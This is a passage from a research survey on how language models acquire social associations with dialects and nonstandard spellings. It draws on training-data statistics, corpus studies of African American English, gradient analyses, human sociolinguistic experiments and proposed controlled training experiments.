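Suppose that 2% of all words in the text occur near signs of a young writer. The PMI with youth is then log₂(0.05 / 0.02), or about 1.3 bits, for "workin" and log₂(0.01 / 0.02), or −1 bit, for "working". The difference is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, whatever the overall rate, because P(a) cancels out.

Raw counts still matter because they determine how reliable the estimate is. A spelling that occurs 20 times, once near a sign of youth, has the same 5% share as "workin", but a single coincidence could have produced that share.

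Comments on a variant can distort all these figures. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 occurrences of "workin" are in comments about the spelling, and that 15 of those comments contain "lazy". Of the other 980, 10 are near "lazy". The comments make up 2% of the occurrences but 60% of the co-occurrences with "lazy", and without them the share near "lazy" falls from 2.5% to about 1%. A search for "workin" would also miss complaints about dropped g's that never quote the word. A model could still link "workin" to those complaints if it had learned that the spelling is an example of a dropped g.

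Bui and colleagues found that naming a German dialect usually produced more bias than quoting text written in it. This would make sense if models had learned much of their bias from text about dialects, which tends to name them. However, the study did not examine any training text, and a name may be a clearer cue than a sample of the dialect.

### Which quantity models learn

A language model learns by predicting the next token from the tokens before it. If it did this perfectly, it would reproduce conditional probabilities such as the 5% and 1% in the example, however common each spelling was.

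There is a more exact result for word embedding models, which are much simpler networks that learn one vector for each word from the words that occur near it. According to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, these vectors capture the main patterns in a table of normalised co-occurrences. The entry for words i and j is

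M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)] ≈ ln [ P_ij / (P_i P_j) ]

where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. In the invented example, the ratio inside the logarithm is 2.5 for "workin" and youth and 0.5 for "working" and youth. The entries are 0.86 and −0.67, close to the logarithms of 0.92 and −0.69. The hundredfold difference in how often the two spellings occur has no effect on them.

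Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together. The months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size, because many other words vary with the time of year and so preserve each month's position. An association between "workin" and teenagers might likewise survive the removal of every sentence that mentions both, if both also occur with the same slang, games and school subjects. This is an extrapolation, since the study covered months, years and places.

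The closest test on social associations in large language models comes from Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they estimated from the model's own training corpus how much more strongly the group was associated with one word than the other, which for this pair is

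Δ = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

They then calculated the rank correlation between Δ and the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They repeated this for snapshots of OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, two models whose developers publish the training text and intermediate weights.

The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From the 2,000th training step, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both models and on both sets of sentences. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose fastest during roughly the first 7% of pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text), while the model was acquiring basic language skills. The analysis controlled for word frequency, so it is good evidence that predictive strength matters separately from how common the words are. However, the result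 is still a correlation, and the sentences name groups such as Italians instead of using their ways of writing.

### When counts and behaviour disagree

Simple counts from the training text can suggest the opposite of what a model learns. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 to write about workers without stating their gender. After further training on example instructions and answers, the model's odds of making the worker a woman were 2.31 times as high as before. The examples contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, which slightly favoured this change, but most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with male words, which opposed it. Part of the change may come from the prompts, because the researchers had to word them differently before and after this training.

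A mismatch can also arise because researchers count something that was not in the model's training text. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) compared a small medical model with the hospital notes used to train it. "Refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes. But in otherwise identical sentences, the model gave "refused" a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Of the model's 32 significant associations, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies, and Soetan concludes that the model itself generated most of its bias.

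That conclusion doesn't follow, because the patients' race came from separate hospital records. Ahsan and Wallace found that only 4.3% of the hospital notes in their study mentioned race, and a model cannot connect "refused" with a patient's race if the note gives no sign of it. ClinicalBERT was also built by training BERT further, so it may have kept associations from BERT's original training text. Research on spelling could easily repeat the mistake of relying on information the model never saw. For example, a database might show that most people who write "workin" are under 20, but a model can learn this only from text that reveals their age.

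### How much African American English the corpora contain

Researchers have measured how often whole language varieties occur in the training text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier developed on tweets to search 12 public training corpora for African American English. The table gives results for six of these corpora. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is an estimate from a sample.

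| Corpus | Documents classified as African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, had the lowest share, and the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 had the highest.

These figures are rough, because the classifier made many mistakes. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts it had found in C4, a large collection of web pages. They found features of African American English in only 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23.0% of those in the highest range, 0.9 and above. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier had learned to recognise topics associated with Black Americans as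 well as their language, and a probe can rely on the same shortcut.

Although African American English makes up a tiny share of C4, the classifier labelled about 280,000 documents as written in it. If only a quarter of those labels were correct, C4 would still contain about 70,000 such documents. C4 was the training data for T5, one of the models in which Hofmann and colleagues found strong racial stereotypes. T5 therefore probably had enough examples to learn associations with African American English.

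Rarity also can't explain which associations a model learns. Appalachian English is presumably rare in these corpora too, but in Hofmann and colleagues' study it evoked the stereotypes only about half as strongly as African American English did. To explain why a model links a dialect with "lazy" and not with "musical", researchers need to know what the text in that dialect contains and what other writers say about the dialect.

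### Lyrics, imitations and filters

Some of the text in C4 identified as African American English appears to be hip hop lyrics rather than everyday language. Deas and colleagues searched for sequences of eight tokens that also appear in a large collection of hip hop lyrics, and found substantial overlap in about 12% of these documents. This is probably an underestimate because no collection of lyrics is complete. The lyrics are not labeled as such in the training text, so a model could associate the themes of the genre with the dialect as a whole.

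Other texts may be imitations. The annotators thought 51% of the texts in which they recognised features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person. The rest included forum posts and company accounts that used the dialect for marketing, such as one that told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Such texts often exaggerate features of the dialect, so a model may learn from a caricature of it.

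The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a language model to generate. These two figures deserve little weight because agreement was no better than chance about stereotypes (κ = −0.021) and only slightly better about appropriateness (κ = 0.188). The annotators agreed much more about whether a writer was a native speaker (κ = 0.619).

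Filtering changes how much dialect remains in the training text and which grammatical features it has. C4's developers removed pages containing any word on a block list, which lowered the share classified as African American English from 0.11% to 0.07%. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web texts from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in African American English than texts in the English associated with white Americans. The two sets were not translations of each other, so differences in topic may explain some of the filters' results. In a separate comparison of sources, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations in African American English than tweets and lyrics.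 But few such transcripts are available online, so this does little to increase the amount of natural speech in the training text.

A filter can weaken or strengthen an association depending on what it removes. Suppose 120 of 1,000 documents in a dialect mention crime, and a filter removes 600 of the others. The dialect becomes less frequent, but the share of its documents that mention crime rises from 12% to 30%. A filter that mainly removed violent lyrics would lower that share. In C4, the block list lowered the share that overlapped with lyrics from nearly 15% to 12%.

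Yahia and colleagues found similarly mixed effects on stereotypes about named groups when they compared models trained on different selections of web text. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised a model's score on one stereotype test by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. The 1.85-point drop could be chance, because a smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across training runs that differed only in random seed.

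### Frequency and linear representations

Frequency might also affect how a model stores an association. Many methods for studying social meaning, including direction removal, assume that a model represents a property linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated when models form linear representations of facts.

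They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it has a hidden state s for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and a final hidden state o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The researchers tested whether a single formula could take the model from s to o for every musician:

o ≈ Ws + b

Merullo and colleagues estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples of the relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the hidden state of "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. The relation's *causality* score is the share of edits that worked, and they treated a relation scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

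They then counted how often the two terms in each fact appeared in the same training sequence. A relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone, such as "Miles Davis", and 0.59 for objects alone, such as "trumpet". In the two larger models, with 6 and 7 billion parameters, scores were consistently high once the terms had occurred together about 1,000 to 2,000 times on average. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000. This was true whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

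Nobody appears to have tested this result on social meaning. Merullo and colleagues left out associations such as the one between pilots and men, because "pilot" does not lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". "Workin" would be even harder to test, since it has no single correct attribute. The correlation with frequency fell to 0.42 in a further test on eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit. The thresholds for facts may therefore not apply to spellings. The study also could not show that frequency causes linear representations, because that would require training new models on altered text.

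In one exception, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but the relation had a causality score of only 44%. The stars and their constellations had occurred together just 21 times on average. A model can evidently learn an association that one linear formula doesn't capture. If researchers found no direction linking a rare spelling such as "workin" to carelessness, the model might still have learned the link in another form.

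Merullo and colleagues also reversed the analysis to estimate how often terms occurred in a model's training text. When they fitted their method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, a model trained on a different corpus, 65% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% of estimates based on the model's output probabilities and accuracy. For co-occurrences, the method barely improved on guessing the average. It might therefore help to estimate how common "workin" was in an undisclosed corpus, but it couldn't yet show how often the word appeared near signs of youth.

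### Learning signals from matched texts

Counts describe the training text, but they do not show how a model would respond to it. *The Dialect Tax* approached this through the gradient of a model's error on a text with respect to its weights. Training moves the weights a small step against this gradient, which is therefore the text's learning signal. For a text x and weights θ, the error and its gradient are

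ℓ(x; θ) = the average of −log p(next token) over the text

g(x; θ) = ∇_θ ℓ(x; θ)

The experiment used nine models that had only been pre-trained and the same 1,200 paired reasoning problems as the study's test of character input. A full gradient has a value for every weight and can contain billions of numbers, so the study compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers in a way that approximately preserves similarity. It then compared the two gradients for each problem and, as a baseline, the gradients for unrelated problems in Standard American English.

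If a model learned mainly from a problem's content, the two versions should have produced more similar gradients than unrelated problems did. The result was the reverse. The average cosine similarity was 0.35 for matched versions and 0.57 for unrelated problems. The study expressed the difference as

z = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / σ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean similarity of matched versions, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are the mean and standard deviation for unrelated problems. Across models and tasks, the mean z was −2.64, so a typical matched pair was 2.64 standard deviations less similar than the average unrelated pair.

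The same calculation for artificially altered texts makes this easier to interpret.

| Text compared with a Standard American English problem | Mean similarity | z |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated problem in Standard American English | 0.57 | 0 |
| Same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | −1.06 |
| Same problem, extra characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.47 | −1.40 |
| Same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 | −2.58 |
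| Same problem in African American English | 0.35 | −2.64 |
| Same problem, random capitals | 0.34 | −2.88 |
| Same problem, alternating capitals | 0.29 | −3.36 |

Changing only the capitalisation had a larger effect than changing the dialect, so the measure seems to respond to unusual written form in general. The baseline may also be high because the "unrelated" problems come from reasoning tests and share a multiple-choice format.

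Form may matter so much because tokens to which the model gave a low probability have a larger effect on training. The gradient of the error with respect to the logit of the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If p was 0.9, the gradient is −0.1, but if p was 0.2, the gradient is −0.8, eight times as large. A few improbable tokens can therefore dominate the training signal from a whole text. All nine models had higher error on African American English, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, so the typical probability they gave the correct next token was about 43% lower.

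The experiment shows that these models would learn differently from the two versions of a problem. It cannot show where an association came from, because the study did not train any models. It measured the next training step that an already trained model would take, which depends on the weights from its earlier training. The models may have assigned African American English a low probability because their training text contained little of it, or because it appeared there mostly in lyrics and not in mathematics problems. *The Dialect Tax* argues that disadvantages for dialects accumulate throughout a model's development, but acknowledges that its experiments cannot identify when they arise.

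A large difference in gradients also doesn't indicate social meaning. Alternating capitals produced the largest difference, but that doesn't imply that a model associates their writer with laziness. Finding out whether learning from a particular text would make "lazy" more likely after African American English requires controlled training or methods that trace a judgement back to individual documents.

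## Salience and exposure in humans and models

Researchers can control the training people receive by teaching them a small invented language. They decide how often each form occurs, who uses it and how reliably, so they know exactly what evidence the learners received. Nguyen and Rosseel cite two such studies when they ask whether frequency and salience affect models the way they affect people.

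### Learning who uses which form

In *Acquiring variation in an artificial language*, Samara, Smith and colleagues (2017) taught adults and five- and six-year-olds to say sentences such as "glim lion bup". "Glim" meant "there are two", the noun was English, and the last word was one of two meaningless particles. Two cartoon speakers, Henry and Katie, said the sentences, and the particle depended on who was speaking. Nobody told the learners this. Each learner heard 256 sentences over four days, with both particles equally common.

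In the first experiment, Henry always used one particle and Katie always used the other. When learners completed sentences on behalf of each speaker, the 30 adults chose the right particle 97% of the time and the 30 children 84%. Both groups were just as accurate with nouns they had not heard in training. Afterwards, all the adults could describe the pattern, but only 40% of the children could. The children who couldn't still scored above chance.

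The second experiment had new learners, and each speaker used a preferred particle only 75% of the time. By the fourth day, adults gave each speaker the preferred particle in 62% of their sentences, while children were still at chance. Children did slightly better when they only had to choose between two sentences (56% correct, where guessing gives 50%). Adults who couldn't describe the pattern showed no significant learning on either test.

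The change from 100% to 75% removes more evidence than it may seem to. If each speaker uses a preferred particle with probability q, the information that the speaker's identity gives about the particle is

I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The speaker's identity provides 1 bit of information about which particle is used when q is 1 and about 0.19 bits when q is 0.75, a drop of about 80%, although both particles remained equally common.

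A language model that predicted the next token perfectly would reproduce each speaker's 75% habit, but many human learners simplified the language. On the first day, 23 of the 30 children overused one particle regardless of who was speaking, and half the adults paired certain particles with certain nouns.

The tests may also have helped the learners. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, a review that discusses these experiments, notes that the first day's test asked learners to speak for both characters, so from the second day they had good reason to suspect that the speaker mattered.

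### Equal evidence, unequal learning

*Social Salience Discriminates Learnability of Contextual Cues in an Artificial Language* (Rácz, Hay and Pierrehumbert, 2017) compared two equally reliable cues. American adults played an online game in which a character named an object, such as "fen", and the player chose the word for a smaller version, such as "fenwun" or "fentas". For some players, the correct ending depended on whether the character was a man or a woman, and for others, on whether the character faced forwards or sideways.

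Players had to answer every training question correctly before taking a test without feedback. Their test scores formed two clusters, one near chance and one near perfect, so Rácz and colleagues counted everyone above the overall average as a good learner.

| Experiment | Good learners, gender cue | Good learners, direction cue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 training words | 25 of 52 (48%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |
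| 6 training words, with new characters in the test | 25 of 48 (52%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| 18 training words | 41 of 56 (73%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

In the experiment with new characters, players who had trained on adults also met children in the test, and vice versa. The players' success shows they had learned a pattern about gender, not just the habits of two individuals.

More exposure did not make up for low salience. Fewer players learned the direction cue from three times as many training words than learned the gender cue from six words. Rácz and colleagues conclude that longer training mainly helped players with the gender cue, but the counts support this only weakly. The share of good learners rose by 25 percentage points for gender and 19 for direction. The longer experiment also differed from the shorter ones in the table because it taught plurals rather than words for small objects.

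Players may have assumed that the direction a character faced had nothing to do with how the character spoke, since a person can turn round at any moment. A visual difference between the pictures is unlikely to explain the result, because an automatic comparison found that changing the character's direction altered the image about as much as changing the character's gender.

Rácz and colleagues attribute the advantage of gender to players having often found it relevant to language before. Salience in this sense comes partly from earlier exposure. Similarly, if a language model already represents writers' ages when a new spelling appears in its training data, it might link the spelling to age more quickly than to an equally well-correlated property that it doesn't yet represent.

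### Indicators, markers and stereotypes

Rácz and colleagues varied the salience of the social cue, but variants themselves also differ in how much people notice them. The sociolinguist William Labov divided them into three groups:

- An *indicator* differs between social groups, but speakers are unaware of it and do not adjust it to the situation.
- A *marker* differs between groups and also between situations. People use it less when they speak carefully, for example, even if they couldn't explain why.
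- A *stereotype* is a variant that people openly discuss. The term refers here to the linguistic form and not to a belief about a group.

In the United States, the dropped g is a stereotype with a popular name. Jaeger and Weatherholtz (2016), in *What the Heck Is Salience?*, note that researchers often explain people's awareness of such forms by the forms' salience, but that salience is hard to define. The explanation is circular if the only evidence that a form is salient is that people talk about it.

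A model can learn about what Labov calls an indicator only from where the form occurs in training text, but it can learn about what he calls a stereotype from people's comments as well. Models might link indicators to social groups even when people do not, because predicting the next token rewards using any regularity, including ones no reader has noticed. Researchers could test this with variants that correlate with writers' ages in a corpus but don't affect people's estimates of those ages.

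### How judgements change as dropped g's accumulate

A listener usually hears a variant several times before forming an opinion of the speaker. In *Listeners' Sensitivity to the Frequency of Sociolinguistic Variables*, Labov, Ash and colleagues (2006) proposed that people have a *sociolinguistic monitor*, a mental process that tracks how often variants occur and adjusts social judgements accordingly. *Properties of the sociolinguistic monitor* (Labov, Ash and colleagues, 2011) gives a fuller account.

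In the original experiments, a woman read a news report containing ten verbs ending in *-ing*. The researchers spliced the recordings to make versions that differed only in how many verbs had a dropped g. They told listeners that she was applying for a job as a newsreader and asked them to rate each version from 1 ("perfectly professional") to 7 ("try some other line of work").

Among 36 students in Philadelphia, the average rating was 1.83 with no dropped g's, 3.19 with one, 5.08 with seven and 5.44 with ten. The first dropped g therefore had almost four times the effect of the last three together. With n dropped g's, the ratings closely followed the curve

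rating ≈ 2.09 + 1.52 ln(n + 1)

Labov and colleagues explain the curve by proportional increases. A second dropped g doubles the number heard so far, while a tenth adds only a ninth to it. They express this idea as

E = a + b(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

where a is the rating of the version with no dropped g's and b sets the size of the effect. Setting a to 2 and b to 1.25 gives 3.25 for one dropped g and 5.66 for ten, close to the real ratings.

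The position of the dropped g's also mattered. In an earlier experiment, 23 students gave different ratings to a version with five dropped g's, all in the first half, and a version with five, all in the second half. Their ratings of the version with the early ones did not differ significantly from their ratings of the version with ten dropped g's.

The penalty also varied by region. The curve was flatter for students in South Carolina, with a slope of 1.17 instead of 1.52. Educated Southerners often drop g's even in formal speech, so these students may have found the form less out of place. In New Hampshire, a first group of students did not follow the logarithmic curve, but a second group did, with a slope of 1.08.

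Averages can also hide differences between listeners. Levon and Fox (2014), in *Social Salience and the Sociolinguistic Monitor*, report that only about 38% of listeners in the 2011 article followed the logarithmic pattern. Another 31% penalised each dropped g about equally, and 31% showed no clear pattern. A model whose ratings fell by the same amount with each dropped g would therefore still resemble some listeners.

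Levon and Fox repeated the experiment with 149 British listeners and found a very different pattern of responses. They argue that dropped g's are less socially salient in Britain than in the United States, and that a form's salience affects both whether and how listeners judge it. This complicates comparisons with the ratings of "workin" that Nguyen and Rosseel collected from British participants, because underlining the word may have made the spelling's effect larger than usual.

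Levon and Buchstaller (2015) found that the sociolinguistic monitor responds to grammar as well as pronunciation. Negative concord, the strongest trigger of models' preference for Standard American English, is a grammatical form.

It is unclear whether the monitor is a separate part of the mind. Labov and colleagues left open whether listeners keep a running count or work out a judgement from the words they remember, but Labov (2012) later considered it likely that people store social information separately. Similarly, a language model might keep a running summary of the writer's style as it processes the text, or it might collect the evidence only when prompted for a rating.

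### What could count as salience in a model

No part of a language model has the job of noticing things, so researchers need a measurable substitute for salience. One candidate is *surprisal*, which measures how unexpected a form v is after the preceding text c:

s(v | c) = −log₂ p(v | c)

In an invented example, a model gives "workin" a probability of 1 in 1,000 in a work email, so the word's surprisal is about 10 bits. In a message full of dropped g's, the probability is 1 in 8 and the surprisal is only 3 bits. Jaeger and Weatherholtz connect salience to this kind of prediction. *Toward a Unified Socio-Cognitive Framework for Salience in Language* compares a surprising word to a green apple among red ones, which also fits a measure that depends on context.

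But unexpected forms do not always have the strongest social meaning. Hofmann and colleagues' randomly edited tweets were harder to predict than African American English but evoked the racial stereotype less strongly. Expected forms can also be salient. Blumenthal-Dramé, Hanulíková and Kortmann (2017) describe in *Perceptual Linguistic Salience* how something can stand out because it is already on a person's mind. For example, a teacher looking for dropped g's will notice "workin" because they expect to find it.

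Surprisal also depends heavily on frequency, since rare words are usually less expected. Researchers would have to compare equally common forms to separate salience from frequency.

Another candidate is the relative size of the change that a spelling makes to the hidden state:

d = ‖h(workin) − h(working)‖ / ‖h(working)‖

The size of the change in a model's activations when it reads a word captures some of what the model does with that word. However, *The Dialect Tax* found that the size of this change poorly predicts its effects. The change may reflect how the tokenizer split the word or which word the model expects next. Researchers could measure only the change along a direction for carefulness, but that measure would be so close to the effect they want to explain that it could hardly count as a cause.

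Researchers could also measure salience by comparing how much attention weight a head gives to "workin" and to "working" in the same position. A word with a high weight is prominent to that head, but it has little effect on the rating if the head copies nothing relevant from it.

The closest match to Labov's stereotypes is explicit comment in the training text. Researchers could divide the number of times people discuss a variant by the number of times it occurs. This ratio describes the evidence available to the model, not what the model learned from it.

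Human salience depends on a person's attention and on their experience of which differences matter socially, so none of these measures is equivalent to it. For example, "shpuld" may have high surprisal and change the hidden state a great deal, while a reader takes it for a typo. Experiments are needed to test whether any of the measures predicts what people notice.

Nguyen and Rosseel's preparatory study suggests a way to obtain the human data. They showed 493 people tweets with unconventional spellings and asked for the first words that came to mind, which included "lazy", "sloppy" and "teenager". For each variant, the share of people who mentioned the spelling or the writer without being asked about either would be a rough salience score. Researchers could then test which model measure best predicts these scores among equally common spellings.

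### Exposure during training

*Exposure* is how much a learner has encountered a pattern. For a model, the amount of text, its order and the number of variants in a prompt could have separate effects.

Researchers can test the effect of the amount of exposure by training small models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how often a variant occurs. An invented spelling such as "workib" would be useful because ordinary text contains no evidence about it. One corpus might include it 1,000 times and another 10,000 times, with the same proportion of careless writers in both. Researchers would need to train several models on each corpus, since random differences between training runs can also change what a model learns.

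They would also need a way to measure the association. In Nguyen and Rosseel's pilot experiments, models that had not been further trained to follow instructions performed poorly and sometimes returned no ratings. For such models, measuring the probabilities of words such as "careless" and "careful", as in matched guise probing, is a better choice.

Researchers can study the order in which a model develops associations and internal representations by using *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. Yahia and colleagues used checkpoints to follow stereotypes about named groups. Researchers could use them to find when "workin" begins to make "careless" more likely, and whether a direction for age or carefulness appears before then. They should retrain their probes at each checkpoint, because the model may change how it represents a property.

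Even if an age direction appeared first, it might not have helped the model learn the association. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same documents in different orders. One would train on many texts about writers' ages before encountering the new spelling, and the other would do so afterwards. If earlier training on age makes it more salient, the first model should learn the link from fewer examples. Both models should finish training on the same mixed text, so that a difference between them does not simply reflect the most recent training data.

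Large models are usually too expensive to retrain for each question. *Influence estimates* offer a cheaper way to connect an output to individual training documents. The output could be the effect of a dropped g on the probability of "careless":

m = log p(careless | workin) − log p(careless | working)

If a model has weights θ and an error of ℓ(z) on a document z, one simple training step on z with learning rate η changes m by approximately

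Δm ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇m(θ)

In an invented example with only two weights, the gradients are (2, −1) and (−3, 4), and η is 0.01. The dot product of the gradients is −10, so Δm is 0.1, which means the document strengthens the link between the dropped g and carelessness. Researchers can estimate a document's total influence by adding the Δm values over the checkpoints nearest to when the model read it.

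Such estimates could help settle whether the association comes mainly from people who write "workin" or from people who complain about it. Researchers would compare the average influence of each group's documents. They would also have to check documents that don't contain "workin", because m can also rise when a text makes "working" seem more careful.

The formula assumes that each document has a small and separate effect, but documents can reinforce or replace one another. If the same complaint appears in thousands of documents, removing any one of them may change nothing. The most convincing check would be to retrain a small model without the documents with the highest estimates and compare it with one trained without an equal number of randomly chosen documents that contain the same spelling.

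### Exposure within a prompt

Researchers could test the effect of exposure within a prompt without training a model. They could give a model written versions of the news report with zero to ten dropped g's and ask how professional the writer seems. They could then check whether the ratings change steadily with each added dropped g or level off, as people's ratings do, and whether early dropped g's affect the ratings more than late ones.

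Nguyen and Rosseel's paired tweets showed that an unconventional spelling has a larger effect when the prompt also contains the conventional one. Researchers who vary the number of dropped g's should therefore keep the total number of *-ing* verbs constant and record how many have the conventional spelling.

Attention provides one possible reason for a flattening curve. Suppose that a head at the end of the prompt attends only to the ten verb endings, and that before the weights are scaled to sum to one, each dropped g has r times the weight of a conventional ending. If n of the ten endings have a dropped g, their share of the head's attention is

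A(n) = rn / (rn + 10 − n)

If r is 1, the share rises in a straight line with the number of dropped g's. If r is 6, a single dropped g receives 6/15, or 40%, of the attention. The table compares these shares with the Philadelphia ratings, which are given as a percentage of the total change in rating between zero and ten dropped g's.

| Dropped g's out of ten | Change in human ratings | Head with r = 1 | Head with r = 6 |
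|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 76% | 30% | 72% |
| 5 | 89% | 50% | 86% |
| 7 | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The value of 6 was chosen to fit the ratings, so the match is not evidence that people or models work this way. The match does show that a single head that favours dropped g's could produce a similar curve without keeping a count. Falling surprisal could also produce a similar curve, because each dropped g makes the next one less surprising.

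Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring r in the heads that affect the rating and then forcing those heads to give every ending equal weight. If the curve became straight, its shape would depend on attention. If it stayed the same, they could check whether the signal for carelessness in the hidden state also flattens or keeps growing while the final rating levels off.

### A proposal for separating frequency from salience

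In natural text, common variants may also attract more comments, so a single corpus cannot easily show whether frequency or comments matter. The following proposal would vary the two separately by training small models on text with four invented verb endings, as in "workib" and "workov".

| | Neutral mentions | Comments that draw attention to the spelling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 occurrences | Ending A | Ending B |
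| 10,000 occurrences | Ending C | Ending D |

For every ending, 90% of the occurrences would be in ordinary messages. Each message would be followed by a description of the writer as "careless" three-quarters of the time and "careful" otherwise. Conventional spellings would have equal numbers of each description. The other 10% of each ending's occurrences would be in sentences about the spelling itself, such as "Everyone notices when someone writes workov" for endings B and D, or "The next line contains workib" for A and C. None of these sentences would mention carefulness, because a complaint about careless writers would strengthen the ending's association with carelessness as well as draw attention to the spelling.

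Four endings can be assigned to four roles in 24 ways, so researchers could train 24 models, each with a different assignment. Then an ending that was unusually easy to learn would not distort the results. The tokenizer should also split all four endings into the same number of tokens.

For each ending v and its conventional equivalent c, the strength of the association would be

J = ln [ p(careless | v) / p(careful | v) ] − ln [ p(careless | c) / p(careful | c) ]

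A model that learned the proportions in the messages perfectly would have a J of ln 3, or about 1.10, for all four endings. Differences between the endings would show that frequency or comments affected how well the model learned the same association. In a made-up example, J is 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.4 for C and 1.1 for D. Comments add 0.3 for a rare ending and 0.7 for a common one, so exposure helps more when the form is salient. The test should include verbs that never had the ending in training, to check whether the model learned about the ending rather than a list of words.

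The researchers would also measure the association internally. Using only conventionally spelled text, they would find a direction w for carelessness and calculate how far each ending moves the hidden state along it:

P = w · [h(v) − h(c)]

They would then remove that direction and measure J again. If comments increased both P and J, and removing the direction eliminated the increase in J, the comments would have strengthened a signal that the model uses. If comments increased P but not J, the model would represent the association more strongly without using it more in its answers. An increase in J alone would suggest the model had learned the link in some other form.

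Researchers could also measure the ending's surprisal, or how unexpected it is, in ordinary messages. If comments raised J without changing surprisal, surprisal could not explain their effect. Saved checkpoints from the same models would show whether comments made the final association stronger or only helped the models learn it sooner.

People could learn a version of the language with far fewer sentences in the same proportions. Comments might help people by drawing their attention to the ending, but might help a model only by giving it more examples. The neutral mentions control for the effect of extra examples, because they give the model just as many without drawing attention to the spelling.

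## How post-training changes the associations

Most people use language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. This *post-training* uses far less text than pre-training, but it can strengthen an association, weaken it or attach it to different cues. It can also leave the association in the model while removing it from the answers people are most likely to check.

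### The stages after pre-training

The first stage is usually *supervised fine-tuning*, also called instruction tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from examples of requests and good answers. Fine-tuning could strengthen an association even if the examples contain no evidence for it. A *base model*, which has had only pre-training, may slightly favour "careless" after "workin" but often fail to give a rating. A fine-tuned model rates the writer every time, so the same slight preference affects its answers more consistently. If the examples include polite refusals to generalise about people, fine-tuning could also hide the association.

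Developers then collect *preference data*, in which a person or another model has chosen the better of two replies to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns to give the chosen reply a higher score by minimising

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score, x is the prompt, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected replies. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own replies, and training makes those with high scores more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It replaces r with

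β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy from before this stage, and β is a constant.

If raters prefer replies in Standard American English, preference training could strengthen a bias against other varieties. It could also hide a bias. Raters will reject a reply that calls Black people lazy, so training makes such statements rare. But if few prompts ask the model to judge someone who writes in African American English, training does little to directly discourage it from applying the same stereotype to that person.

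### Comparing checkpoints

OLMo's developers publish the model's weights after each training stage, so researchers can see when a bias changes. Yahia and colleagues found almost no change in OLMo 2 1B. The model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 59.1% of pairs after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9% after DPO and 59.4% late in a final stage of reinforcement learning. The test doesn't ask the model for an opinion, so a learned habit of refusing would not affect the result.

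*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that age bias in a newer OLMo model's hiring decisions grew during supervised fine-tuning, then hardly changed. The influence of applicants' qualifications also grew most at that stage, so the model may simply have become more responsive to everything in an application.

The content of the training data can matter more than the training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a bias towards harmless options in one version of OLMo to DPO. Another version went through the same stages but did not acquire the bias. The first version's preference data compared chat replies, while the second's compared solutions to reasoning tasks. None of these studies examined dialect or spelling.

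### When "black" means a colour

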